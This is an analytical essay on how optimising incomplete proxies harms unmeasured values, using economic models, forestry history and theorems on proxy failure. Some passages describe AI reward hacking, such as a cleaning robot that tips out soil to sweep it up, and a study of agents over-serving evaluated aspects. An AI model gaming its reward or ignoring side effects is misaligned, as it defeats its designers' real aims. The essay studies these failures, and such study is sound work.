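Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad, or even worse than the initial one. After the proof, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and acknowledge that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". They need a second theorem, with further conditions, to show when optimisation leads to serious losses.

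Changing the weights in the example shows why. Suppose revenue and engagement quality matter three times as much as the other two features, so that utility is 3A + 3B + C + D. The starting state (3, 3, 6, 6) is now worth 30. The final state is the same as before, with C and D at zero, but it is now worth 42.4, close to the 44.7 of the best feasible state. Optimising the crude proxy A + B therefore achieves most of the available benefit. If the limit applied to the sum of the features instead of the sum of their squares, putting everything into A and B would be the best choice, and optimising the proxy would do no harm.

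The outcome is far worse if utility is instead the product of the four features, A × B × C × D, so that each has value only when the others are present. The starting state is then worth 324 and the balanced state (5, 5, 5, 5) is worth 625, but the final state is worth nothing, however much revenue it brings in. Yudkowsky thinks that some human values are like this, and that a future without novelty, or without anyone to experience it, would be worth almost nothing whatever else it contained. With a plain sum, a feature that falls to zero removes only its own contribution. Theorem 1 holds in both cases, so it doesn't show which is closer to what people actually value.

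## Does that harm require anyone to game the metric?

No, a metric can rise with no cheating and every figure correct while the things it leaves out get worse. This happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the robot never produces a false number. But their robot can reach any state its resources allow, and a sceptic might doubt that ordinary employees or officials do similar damage without cheating. An economic model of a worker with two tasks and the history of German forestry both suggest that they can. A harder objection to answer is that the difference between gaming and honest damage seems to disappear if the metric stands for everything people value.

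### Four combinations

When a metric rises, whether somebody gamed it is a separate question from whether something it doesn't measure got worse. The cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues imagine can illustrate all four combinations of answers. Suppose it earns a point for every mess it clears up. The points are a proxy for a clean office and don't measure anything else in the room.

| | No unmentioned feature gets worse | An unmentioned feature gets worse |
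|---|---|---|
| **Nobody games the metric** | The robot mops up spilt coffee. | The robot takes a short cut so that it can mop up more coffee per hour, and breaks a vase on the way. |
| **Somebody games the metric** | The robot drops a piece of paper and picks it up again, over and over. | The robot tips soil out of the plant pots so that it can sweep it up, and the plants die. |

Amodei and colleagues also describe a robot that creates work for itself to earn more reward. The robot that breaks the vase by taking a short cut, however, earns its points properly. It has mopped up more coffee, and a perfect record of its work would confirm this. It breaks the vase because the vase is in the way and breaking it doesn't affect the points.

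Amodei and colleagues list negative side effects and reward hacking as separate research problems, though they attribute both to a wrong objective. Either could occur even if a robot learned perfectly from unlimited data. Possible causes of reward hacking include sensors that show only part of the office, bugs in complicated software, and rewards that the robot can tamper with, but a robot can cause a side effect such as breaking a vase without any of these. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same distinction.

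### A worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) try to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and workers would respond to a bonus. Part of their answer is that most jobs involve several tasks, so a bonus for one task affects how much attention the worker gives to the others. They mention a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought that teachers would work harder, while opponents thought that they would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Teachers could do what the opponents predicted without cheating.

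A small version of the model shows how this works. A worker puts effort t<sub>1</sub> into task 1, such as teaching basic skills, and t<sub>2</sub> into task 2, such as encouraging curiosity. The employer can measure task 1 exactly but can't measure task 2 at all. The effort costs the worker

C = ½t<sub>1</sub>² + ½t<sub>2</sub>² + ½t<sub>1</sub>t<sub>2</sub>.

The last term makes the tasks compete, because more effort on one makes further effort on the other more tiring. The worker also cares about the job, and gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of effort on either task. The employer then adds a bonus of b for each unit of task 1, so the worker maximises

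(1 + b)t<sub>1</sub> + t<sub>2</sub> − C.

The worker adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two equations:

t<sub>1</sub> + ½t<sub>2</sub> = 1 + b  
t<sub>2</sub> + ½t<sub>1</sub> = 1

For bonuses between 0 and 1, the solution is t<sub>1</sub> = (2 + 4b)/3 and t<sub>2</sub> = (2 − 2b)/3. The table shows the worker's efforts (t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>) in this case and two others. When the tasks are independent, the last term of the cost is missing. When they help each other, it has a minus sign.

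| Bonus on task 1 | Tasks compete | Tasks are independent | Tasks help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.67, 0.67) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 0.5 | (1.33, 0.33) | (1.5, 1) | (2.67, 2.33) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (3.33, 2.67) |

When the tasks compete, a bonus of 1 triples the effort on task 1 and ends all effort on task 2. Nobody misreports anything, and the employer gets every unit of task 1 that it pays for. The worker would still get satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of task 2. But after 2 units of task 1, even the first bit of effort on task 2 brings a burden of 1 per unit, which cancels that satisfaction, so the worker has no reason to start.

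The bonus diverts effort from task 2 only when the tasks compete. If they are independent, the bonus raises task 1 and doesn't affect task 2. If they help each other, as reading practice might help pupils to discuss books, a bonus on task 1 raises both. So leaving task 2 out of the metric isn't enough to harm it, and the high-dimensional argument depends on its premise about competition here too.

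The harm also depends on the worker being motivated by more than money. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some of the higher skills without a financial reward. A worker who cared only about money would never have put any effort into task 2, so the bonus could not draw effort away from it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out which bonus is best for the employer and the worker together. Let B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> be what the employer gains from one more unit of each task. With competing tasks and an exact measure, their formula reduces to b = B<sub>1</sub> − ½B<sub>2</sub>. If both gains are 1, the best bonus is 0.5. Effort on task 2 halves, but together they are still better off than with no bonus. If B<sub>1</sub> is still 1 but B<sub>2</sub> is 2, the best bonus is zero, so the employer should pay a fixed wage even though it can measure task 1 perfectly.

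Their example of a home remodelling contract is more extreme. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without these. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how that work is divided between tasks. Any reward for punctuality, however small, then gives the contractor a reason to put all their effort into punctuality, so the homeowner does best to pay only the fixed fee.

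Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often reward it, and commercial buyers find it easier to specify and monitor quality. The evidence is only suggestive because, as they acknowledge, homeowners also change their plans a lot, which could make a deadline clause useless.

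### The German forests

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (2020 paperback), a book about why large state schemes fail, describes how officials in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony worried about a growing shortage of wood. States had long treated their forests mainly as a source of revenue. Scott writes, admitting slight exaggeration, that the crown's interest came down to a single number, the revenue from the timber it could extract each year.

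The foresters measured timber carefully. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with the matching nail, then counted the nails they had left to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size should hold and checked the results against real trees.

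Foresters then remade the forests to produce more of what they were measuring. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one) and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce became the favourite because it was hardy, grew fast and sold well. The new forests were a great success by the chosen measure. They reversed the decline in the wood supply, made the land more profitable and shortened the time between harvests.

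The peasants lost the grazing, food, raw materials and medicines the old forest had given them. Removing underbrush and dead trees also greatly reduced the variety of insects, birds and mammals. Nothing in Scott's account suggests anybody faked the timber figures. The wood was real, but it grew on land the mixed forest had occupied, and the foresters' tables didn't record grazing or medicinal bark. The losses would have been worse if the plan had fully succeeded, but people living nearby went on grazing animals and taking firewood, and the state couldn't police such large forests well enough to stop them.

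Timber suffered too, so this isn't purely a case of harm to features the metric left out. A single crop could take eighty years to mature, and the problems took about a century to show clearly. The first spruces grew so well largely because they were using up soil the old forest had built. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The foresters had wanted "the greatest possible constant volume of wood", so the early harvests were a poor guide even to their own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal, and it didn't require gaming either.

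However, the two kinds of damage came at different times. The peasants lost the mixed forest while the first spruces were growing well, so their loss didn't depend on the later drop in timber. Growing timber then turned out to require some of the features that the foresters had ignored, such as insects and soil. Scott tells the story as a parable about institutions with narrow interests and doesn't put a figure on what the peasants lost, so we can't tell from his account whether the extra timber was worth it.

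### Whether the two claims are really one

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that there is only one problem. If average speed is meant to measure everything good about the hypothetical city, then a road scheme that raises speed but makes the city worse fits the broad definition of gaming. Every side effect that does more harm than good would then count as a case of the proxy failing, and the two claims would be the same.

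Neth's "proxy failure" is a single category of this kind. It covers the harm that can follow from Goodhart's law, reward hacking and what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple metric replaces a richer value. One of Neth's examples shows why a single category is attractive. A university department maximises its publication count, and at first its research improves. Later the staff stop caring about significance and originality, and publish many variations of the same paper. One could call this gaming, because the count rises while the research gets worse, or neglect, because the papers exist and the count is correct.

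Wang and Huang's preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI systems and extends the word "hacking" to include neglect. In its model, an AI agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent's behaviour reflects partly the evaluation and partly the designer's real aims.

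Suppose two aspects are equally important, but the evaluation covers only one. If each aspect improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the real aims, it puts 80 per cent of its effort into the evaluated aspect, when an even split would be best. Wang and Huang call this reward hacking, although the agent doesn't deceive anyone or tamper with anything. Their main distinction is between gaming an evaluation and degrading the evaluation system itself.

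In an online discussion of Goodhart's law, one commenter separated two problems: agents can fake their behaviour once they know which metric matters, and the metric can drift away from what people really want. Another commenter replied that gaming is hard to separate from specifying the goal badly. This is partly right, because an agent can only game a metric where it departs from the goal, so every successful trick exposes a fault in the metric. Measures that are easy to check can make both problems worse, as Amodei and colleagues point out. If the designers check only for visible dirt, for example, a cleaning robot can hide a mess or break a vase without losing any reward.

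But a metric can have faults that nobody uses to fake a result. The parks are gone, though no official has tampered with a sensor. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what people meant average speed to stand for. If they meant the good of the city, and not just the speed of traffic, then net harm requires gaming by definition, but only because "gaming" now includes honest work that was measured accurately.

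Even on this wide reading, the two claims still differ. In the recommendation system from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, diversity and well-being can both fall from 6 to 5 while true utility rises from 18 to its maximum of 20. The proxy and the goal rise together, so nobody has gamed the metric on either reading, but both features the proxy leaves out get worse. The link between proxy and goal can also fail when no feature is neglected, as when an employer picks the candidate with the luckiest test score.

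### Three tests

To find the cause of a particular harm, it can help to ask whether the harm would go away if the agent were honest, if the measurement were exact, or if the metric included the missing feature. Each of these thought experiments changes one thing and leaves everything else the same.

| Harm | Honest agent | Exact measurement | Missing feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city has a misleading average because officials moved the sensors | Goes away | Goes away, if the city measures every street | Remains |
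| An employer is disappointed by a candidate with a lucky score | Remains | Goes away | Remains |
| The city loses parks to wider roads | Remains | Remains | Goes away |
| A worker neglects task 2 for a bonus on task 1 | Remains | Remains | Goes away |
| Peasants lose the mixed forest to spruce | Remains | Remains | Goes away |

In the last three rows, only adding the missing feature removes the harm. More honest agents or more accurate measurements would not help, because the agents were already honest and the measurements were already good.

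Honest work can leave the unmeasured features worse off than cheating does. Suppose the employer of the two-task worker stops paying a bonus and instead demands 1.33 units of task 1. A worker who can falsify the record without risk will keep doing 0.67 units of each task and report twice the true amount of task 1. An honest worker has to do the full 1.33 units, and effort on task 2 falls to 0.33. The cheat does only half the required work on task 1 but twice as much of task 2 as the honest worker.

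Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who cheated by giving pupils in her geography classes the answers to a statewide test of basic skills. An honest teacher under the same pressure might have spent geography lessons on test practice. The pupils would then have learned more basic skills and perhaps less geography.

More accurate measurement can have a similar effect. A noisy measure makes a worker's pay risky, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula recommends a smaller bonus when the measure is less reliable. For the two-task worker, it becomes

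b = (B<sub>1</sub> − ½B<sub>2</sub>) / (1 + ¾rσ²),

where σ² is the variance of the measurement error and r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk. Suppose both tasks are worth 1 to the employer and rσ² is 4/3. The best bonus is then 0.25, and the worker puts 0.5 into task 2. If the employer finds an exact measure of task 1, the best bonus rises to 0.5 and effort on task 2 falls to 0.33. The employer and the worker gain overall, but the unmeasured task gets less attention than it did when the measurement was poor.

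Adding the missing feature helps only if it is given enough weight. With a bonus of 1 on task 1, the employer needs a bonus of 0.5 on task 2 to keep effort on task 2 at its original 0.67. With a bonus of only 0.25, that effort falls to 0.33. To prevent that drop in this example, the bonus on task 2 must be at least half the bonus on task 1, because each extra unit of task 1 adds half a unit to the cost of further effort on task 2.

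This test identifies a cause, but it may be impossible to carry out. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model left out task 2 because he couldn't measure it. Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer who knows about the vase can penalise the robot for breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer may not be able to list every such accident in advance.

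Contracts have the same weakness. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a faulty reward for an AI system to a contract that fails to align a worker's incentives with the employer's aims. A complete contract would align them in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that complete contracts are infeasible for AI systems because there are too many possible situations to specify and human values are hard to translate into a reward.

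If a designer adds only some of the missing features, the harm may move to one that is still missing. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe factory workers paid for each item they make. If the employer doesn't check quality, the workers may make more items and make them badly. If it does, they may wear out the machines instead.

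## When does the harm outweigh the gain?

Optimising a metric can harm what it leaves out and still be worthwhile. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task example, the best bonus halved the worker's effort on the unmeasured task, but the employer and worker were jointly better off than with no bonus. Whether the losses outweigh the gains depends largely on how good things were at the start and how far the neglected features can fall.

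### The symmetry objection

A commenter in an online discussion of AI systems that seek power gave a reason to doubt that harm is the usual result. Suppose a system maximises the number of paperclips, and let Y be an arbitrary quantity that nobody looks after, such as the commenter's example of the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses. Without any known connection between paperclips and Y, making more paperclips should be as likely to raise Y as to lower it. If it tended to lower Y, it would tend to raise 1 − Y, which is just as arbitrary, so there can't be a general rule that arbitrary quantities fall.

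The fact that a metric omits thousands of features doesn't by itself show that most of them will get worse. If a city widens its roads, for example, the share of front doors that are blue might change, but there is no reason to expect it to fall, since the share in other colours would then rise.

The commenter's own answer was that the things people value aren't arbitrary. The world is already set up to maintain the number of happy people, so a disturbance will probably lower it. Amodei and colleagues gave much the same reason for expecting a robot's side effects to be bad. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's online essay *All I know is Goodhart* makes the point more generally. Pushing a proxy far enough changes the world so much that the proxy stops tracking the goal, and pushing it further is like acting at random. Random changes tend to do harm when people have already achieved much more of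 the goal than chance would produce.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell break the symmetry in another way, by assuming that every valued feature uses up resources. Keeping a park clean takes labour, for example, so an optimiser short of labour will let litter build up. Their model predicts nothing about blue doors unless blue paint costs more than other colours.

Even where the symmetry holds, optimising X may leave Y unchanged but make it harder to raise. Suppose a city has 10 units of land for roads and parks, with 2 used for roads, 1 for parks and 7 idle. If the city expands its roads to 8 units, it still has 1 unit of parks. But before the expansion, it could have had up to 8 units of parks without giving up any road, and now it can have only 2. The participants in the discussion settled on the weaker claim that Y may not fall but generally becomes harder to raise.

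This kind of loss can happen even when the starting point is poor. Another comment on *All I know is Goodhart* imagines people who value only seeing the colour red, in a world where red is scarce. If they build a machine to make sure they see red forever, but describe the intended viewer slightly wrongly, the machine may end up showing red to itself. They would then lose the chance of a better world, even though they had little to lose in the existing one.

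### The nail factory

*Constructing Goodhart* looks for net harm in a more ordinary setting, the old story of Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In the essay's simplified version, the nails' economic value depends on their number, size and strength, and every decision the factory makes affects that value through at least one of these.

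Buying more machines changes only the number of nails, so a manager who counts nails will make good decisions about machines. The count can mislead the manager about the mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails but also smaller ones. The number of nails would be a safe proxy for every decision only if each decision affected value solely through that number.

However, a smaller mould is sometimes better. A factory that makes giant, useless nails can shrink its mould and make more nails, each a better size. If the factory had picked its mould at random, the mould would be as likely to be too big as too small. So from a random starting point, optimising the proxy is as likely to help as to harm the features that people value but the proxy leaves out.

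Real factories don't start at random, because people usually agree to changes that improve one measure of performance without hurting any other. The remaining changes are contentious, such as those that set the sales department against quality assurance. The essay therefore argues that most real systems are probably on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no valued feature can improve without another getting worse. From there, making more nails must mean making them smaller or weaker. The definition guarantees only that at least one other objective will suffer, although the essay claims that all of them will.

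The essay has no data on how many real systems have reached the frontier. For example, a city that could still speed up its traffic just by retiming the lights hasn't reached it.

Even on the frontier, the next step doesn't necessarily do net harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory uses 1,000 kg of steel a day and a smaller nail is worth less.

| Weight of each nail | Nails per day | Value of each nail | Value per day |
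|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g | 20,000 | 3p | £600 |
| 20 g | 50,000 | 2p | £1,000 |
| 10 g | 100,000 | 1.2p | £1,200 |
| 5 g | 200,000 | 0.4p | £800 |
| 2 g | 500,000 | 0.05p | £250 |

As a factory raises its nail count, its nails get smaller. A perfectionist factory that starts with 50 g nails gains from this until the nails reach 10 g. After that, each rise in the count lowers the total value. The total is still higher at 5 g than it was at 50 g, but somewhere below 5 g the factory would have done better to ignore the count. A factory that starts at 10 g loses from the first step.

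### Why a proxy looks good at first

A reply in the discussion under *Constructing Goodhart* suggests why people choose proxies that eventually do harm. As long as there are spare resources, someone who wants to maximise x + y can raise x without changing y, so x is a good guide to the total. More x means less y only once the spare resources run out. People who judge the proxy before then will find it reliable.

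A comment on *All I know is Goodhart* gives a numerical example in which true value is x + 2y. People have only ever seen y at 10 and x between 1 and 4. Because x accounts for every change in value they have seen, they adopt it as their proxy. They then raise x from 2 to 10, which raises value from 22 to 30.

However, x and y draw on a single pool of 20 units, which runs out when x reaches 10. Each further unit of x takes away a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Value falls back to 22 when x reaches 18, and to 20 when x uses the whole pool.

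The commenter concludes that knowing about Goodhart's law isn't enough for people to know when to stop raising x. If x and y had used up the whole pool at the start, even the first step would have done harm. If the pool were unlimited, or if y were worth less than x, people could keep raising x forever without net harm. People who have never seen y change can't tell which of these situations they are in.

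### How much must be lost

Armstrong writes down what has to be true for optimising a proxy to be worse than some default policy, such as carrying on as before. Let U be the true value, V the proxy, and W = U − V the part of the true value that the proxy misses. The default policy is better if

E[W | default] − E[W | maximise V] > E[V | maximise V] − E[V | default],

where E means the expected value under each policy. The right-hand side is the proxy's gain, and the left-hand side is the loss in everything else.

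In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, optimisation raises the proxy by 8.14 but lowers W, the value the proxy leaves out, by 12, a net harm of 3.86. If revenue and engagement quality matter three times as much as the other two features, W also includes the part of their value that the proxy doesn't count. W then rises from 24 to 28.3, and there is no net harm.

The inequality only rearranges the statement that the default of doing nothing is better, so it can't show how often that is true. It does show that the more an optimiser raises the proxy, the more value must be lost elsewhere before the result is worse than the default.

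Armstrong is mainly interested in what a system could learn from the inequality. Suppose a system is given V but not W, and assigns any given W the same probability as −W. The possible errors then cancel out on average, so the system should maximise V. This resembles the symmetry objection. Armstrong illustrates it with a nail factory, where the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal and the goal is the number of true nails. A powerful system that maximises pieces of metal would presumably make very few nails. If W had the opposite sign, the goal would be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, and the same system would achieve it extremely well.

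But nobody has that second goal. With the added information that maximising V harms its designers' real goal, the system can rule out more than half of the possibilities and no longer has reason to maximise V blindly. A commenter doubted that this would help much, because the inequality is about one policy, and the system might find a different one that scores nearly as well on V and does just as much damage.

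### Theorem 2

Armstrong takes the harm as given, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell try to predict it with their second theorem. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the cost limit is compact. A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. So whatever the level, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that either exceeds the cost limit or is worse than that level.

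Under this condition, optimising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. For any level of utility, however low, and any feature that the proxy omits, optimisation will eventually push utility down to that level or below if the feature can fall far enough. The theorem also shows that if the condition fails, a robot could maximise at least one incomplete proxy while utility kept returning to some fixed level or better.

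The condition is likely to hold when each further gain in a feature is worth less than the last, or costs more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two in what they call sensitivity, which is roughly how much utility rises when one more unit of resources goes into a feature. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of revenue is 1/(2A), which is 0.17 when A is 3 and 0.07 when A is 7. A trade is worth making while the feature that gains has a higher sensitivity than the feature that loses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the sets are compact if three things are true:

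- each feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature grows, and tends to zero;
- utility and cost are both sums of separate contributions from each feature;
- the cost of a little more of any feature never falls below some fixed positive amount.

Neth gives a case where compactness fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x always allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, however little x is left. The states (−10, 7) and (−100, 52) are both allowed and both worth 4, and the set of allowed states worth at least 4 is unbounded. In this case, maximising the proxy also maximises true utility, wherever the lower bounds are.

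### One proxy, two starting points

Neth's main example shows how much the starting point matters. People care about two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and true utility is x + y. The cost limit is

2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20,

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32 and utility is about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so people maximise x alone.

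Suppose they start at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units, and the optimiser uses the spare units before it cuts y.

| State (x, y) | y lost for each further unit of x, at this point | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 1.5 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 9 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | y can't fall further | 4.25 |

Utility rises only while there are spare units. It falls back to its starting value by (4, 2) and ends at about 4.25, so the optimisation has done net harm.

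Now suppose people start at (2, 2), where utility is 4. There are more spare units, so x can rise to 4 while y stays at 2, and utility reaches 6. From there the optimiser takes the same path as before and utility again ends at 4.25. Most of the gain is lost, but the result is still slightly better than the starting point. The proxy, the values and the cost limit are the same in both cases, yet optimisation does harm in the first and a little good in the second.

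### Two criticisms of compactness

Compactness holds in this example, so Theorem 2 applies, yet people who start at (2, 2) end up better off. Neth's first criticism is that the theorem guarantees harm only if some neglected feature can fall far enough. If y could fall to −5, x would end at about 4.32 and utility at about −0.68, which is worse than either starting point. If y couldn't fall below 2, the optimiser would stop at (4, 2), where utility is 6, and even people who started at (3, 3) would lose nothing.

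Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement as one of the theorem's two key criteria. Compactness alone therefore doesn't explain why a proxy fails, since the lower bounds in a real case may not meet the requirement.

Neth also gives an example in which compactness holds and optimising the proxy does no harm. He changes the constraint to 2<sup>x+3</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, so that any given level of x uses up eight times as much of the limit as before. True utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The optimiser cuts x to 0 and raises y to about 3.58. This is also the best feasible state, because raising x would lower y by enough to reduce true utility.

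Neth's other criticism is that compactness excludes any utility function with a floor. If utility could never fall below −10, every feasible state would be worth at least −10, including states with less and less of everything, because the resource limit never prevents anyone from having less. The definition of compactness ignores the features' lower bounds, so this set of states is unbounded and therefore not compact. But proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

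To show this, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e<sup>−(x+y)</sup>), which keeps utility between 0 and 1 and ranks the states as before. Optimising x from (3, 3) now lowers utility from 0.998 to 0.986. The optimiser makes the same moves to the same inferior state, but Theorem 2 no longer covers the case. Neth adds that another reason to reject unbounded utility functions is that they cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

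Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude cases where utility has a floor because they set out to show that the damage can exceed any given amount, which a floor would make impossible. A weaker condition should be enough to show only that a proxy will leave people worse off than they are now.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Both build on the result (Theorem 1) that fully optimising a proxy leaves every feature the proxy omits at its minimum.

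**Minimal Balance** holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then can't lead to a best state. Neth defends the condition by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The best state is the ideal settlement, which would presumably give something to at least one party that the proxy doesn't represent. The condition can still fail, as in the example where x used too many resources to be worth having.

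Minimal Balance shows only that the result falls short of the best possible. To establish net harm, we have to compare the result with the present state. Minimal Balance holds in the main example, whose best state is (3.32, 3.32), but people who start at (2, 2) still gain from the proxy.

**Actual Balance** holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In the main example, the best state with y at 0 has utility 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

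Neth measures the damage in two corresponding ways. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state the proxy leads to. In the example, it is about 2.4. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the final state. It is 1.75 for people who start at (3, 3) and −0.25 for people who start at (2, 2), which means that the second group gains.

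Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a precise scale of value, and the ranking can have gaps. Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best. Squeezing utility into the range from 0 to 1 therefore affects neither condition, although it destroys compactness.

### Is the present balanced?

Neth argues that Actual Balance is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. His research department can probably publish more papers and accept slightly less significant ones. But if the papers had minimal significance, no number of them would make the research better than it is now. He compares this with Chesterton's fence, the advice not to take down a fence before finding out why someone put it up.

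The condition is easier to accept for some features than for others. Few people would give up all breathable air for any increase in traffic speed. Reasonable residents could disagree about whether a city with no parks would be better than the present one if it were much richer and its people spent far less time in traffic. The mathematics shows that people need to decide whether any gain could make up for having the least possible amount of the neglected feature, but it can't decide that for them.

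A guaranteed minimum can also make a harmful proxy harmless without any change to the proxy. If a law stopped y from falling below 2, the best state with the minimum amount of y would be (4, 2). That state is worth 6, no less than the starting point (3, 3), so Actual Balance would no longer hold there.

Actual Balance is sufficient for net harm but not necessary, as the recommendation system shows. Suppose all four features start at 4, so that utility is 16. If only diversity or only well-being fell to 0, the other three features could still add up to 17.3, so the loss could be worth it and Actual Balance doesn't hold. But optimising revenue and engagement quality drives both diversity and well-being to 0, and utility falls to 14.14. Checking the neglected features one at a time can therefore miss harm that comes from losing several together.

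### How soon the harm begins

All of these theorems describe where optimisation ends up if it continues indefinitely. Neth acknowledges the familiar complaint about such results, Keynes's "in the long run we are all dead", but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before proxies fail.

The order of the trades matters here, as it did for the recommendation system. On the path from (3, 3) in the table, utility doesn't drop below 6 until the optimiser has made about 80 per cent of its total gain in x, but an optimiser that began by cutting y to 0 would lower utility to 3 at once. Actual Balance holds in both cases because it depends only on the starting point and the feasible states.

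The theorems also give no way to convert steps into years. A spruce forest grows over decades, while a recommendation system can change its rankings many times a day.

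## Is it the simplicity of the metric that does the damage?

Simplicity alone does not cause the damage. A very simple metric can be harmless in a world with thousands of valued features, and a metric that covers all of them can still lead to a bad result. Simplicity matters under some conditions, which depend on what "simple" means.

In one sense, a metric is simple if it depends on few variables. Average traffic speed is a single variable, while the quality of a city depends on hundreds. In another sense, a metric is simple if it contains little information about what people value. Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

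A metric can be simple in one sense but not the other. If a city adds up the ratings of its hundred services, the metric has a hundred variables but contains almost no information about which services matter most. A metric's length also doesn't show how much information it contains. A neural network with billions of random parameters takes a lot of space to store but contains no information about anyone's values.

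### How the loss grows with the number of features

Suppose a city divides a budget B among n services, and a service that receives x produces value √x. Returns diminish, since a service needs four times the money to produce twice the value. The total value is the sum over all the services.

The best plan is an equal split. If one service had more money than another, moving a little to the poorer one would add more value than it took away. Each service therefore gets B/n, and the total is

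n × √(B/n) = √(nB).

Now suppose the city's metric covers only k of the services. To maximise it, the city splits the whole budget equally among those k and gives the others nothing. The total value is then √(kB), which is √(k/n) of the best possible value.

With 100 services and a budget of 100, the best total is 100. Optimising a metric that covers one service gives a total of 10, or 10 per cent of the best. Covering 25 services gives 50, and the metric must cover 81 to reach 90. If the city had 10,000 services, optimising a metric that covered one would give only 1 per cent of the best total.

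Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system is the same model in different units, with each feature standing for √x. Setting n = 4, k = 2 and B = 100 gives the system's best total of 20 and its final total of 14.14.

This model adds the services' values together instead of multiplying them, so small omissions from the metric do fairly little harm. Optimising a metric that misses one service in 100 still delivers 99.5 per cent of the best value.

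Whether optimising a metric does harm also depends on the starting point. With a metric that covers 16 services, a city that now funds only nine equally would rise from 30 to 40, while one that already funds all 100 equally would fall from 100 to 40.

The damage also depends on how much money the city moves to the service it measures. The table shows what happens as the city takes that money from the other 99 services, starting from an equal split among all 100.

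| Money left for each unmeasured service | Money for the measured service | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 77.1 |
| 0.1 | 90.1 | 40.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.01 | 19.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 |

Taking half the money from every unmeasured service reduces the total value by less than a quarter. The final cut, from 0.01 to 0, moves less than 1 per cent of the budget but removes half of the remaining value.

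### When many features do no harm

If a service that receives x produces value x instead of √x, every unit of money adds the same value wherever it goes, and the total is B however the city divides the money. Optimising a metric that covers only one service therefore still achieves the best possible total, whether the city has 100 services or a million.

Between these two cases, let each service produce x<sup>p</sup>, where p is between 0 and 1 and a smaller p means that returns diminish faster. The metric then delivers a fraction (k/n)<sup>1−p</sup> of the best. For a metric that covers one service in 100, this gives:

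| p | Share of the best total |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 63% |
| 1 | 100% |

The number of neglected services is the same in every row. Only the rate at which returns diminish has changed.

Optimising a simple metric can cause a loss even when true utility is a plain sum of features. In Neth's main example, true utility is x + y, but maximising x alone loses over a third of the best possible total because each extra unit of x costs more than the last. The loss disappears only if the cost of each feature also rises linearly.

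The measured features also have to include one that gives the best return. If an unmeasured service produced twice as much value per unit of money as any measured one, optimising the metric would produce half the best possible total. In this straight-line case, the loss depends only on the best unmeasured service. Adding a thousand more unmeasured services, none better than that one, would not change the loss.

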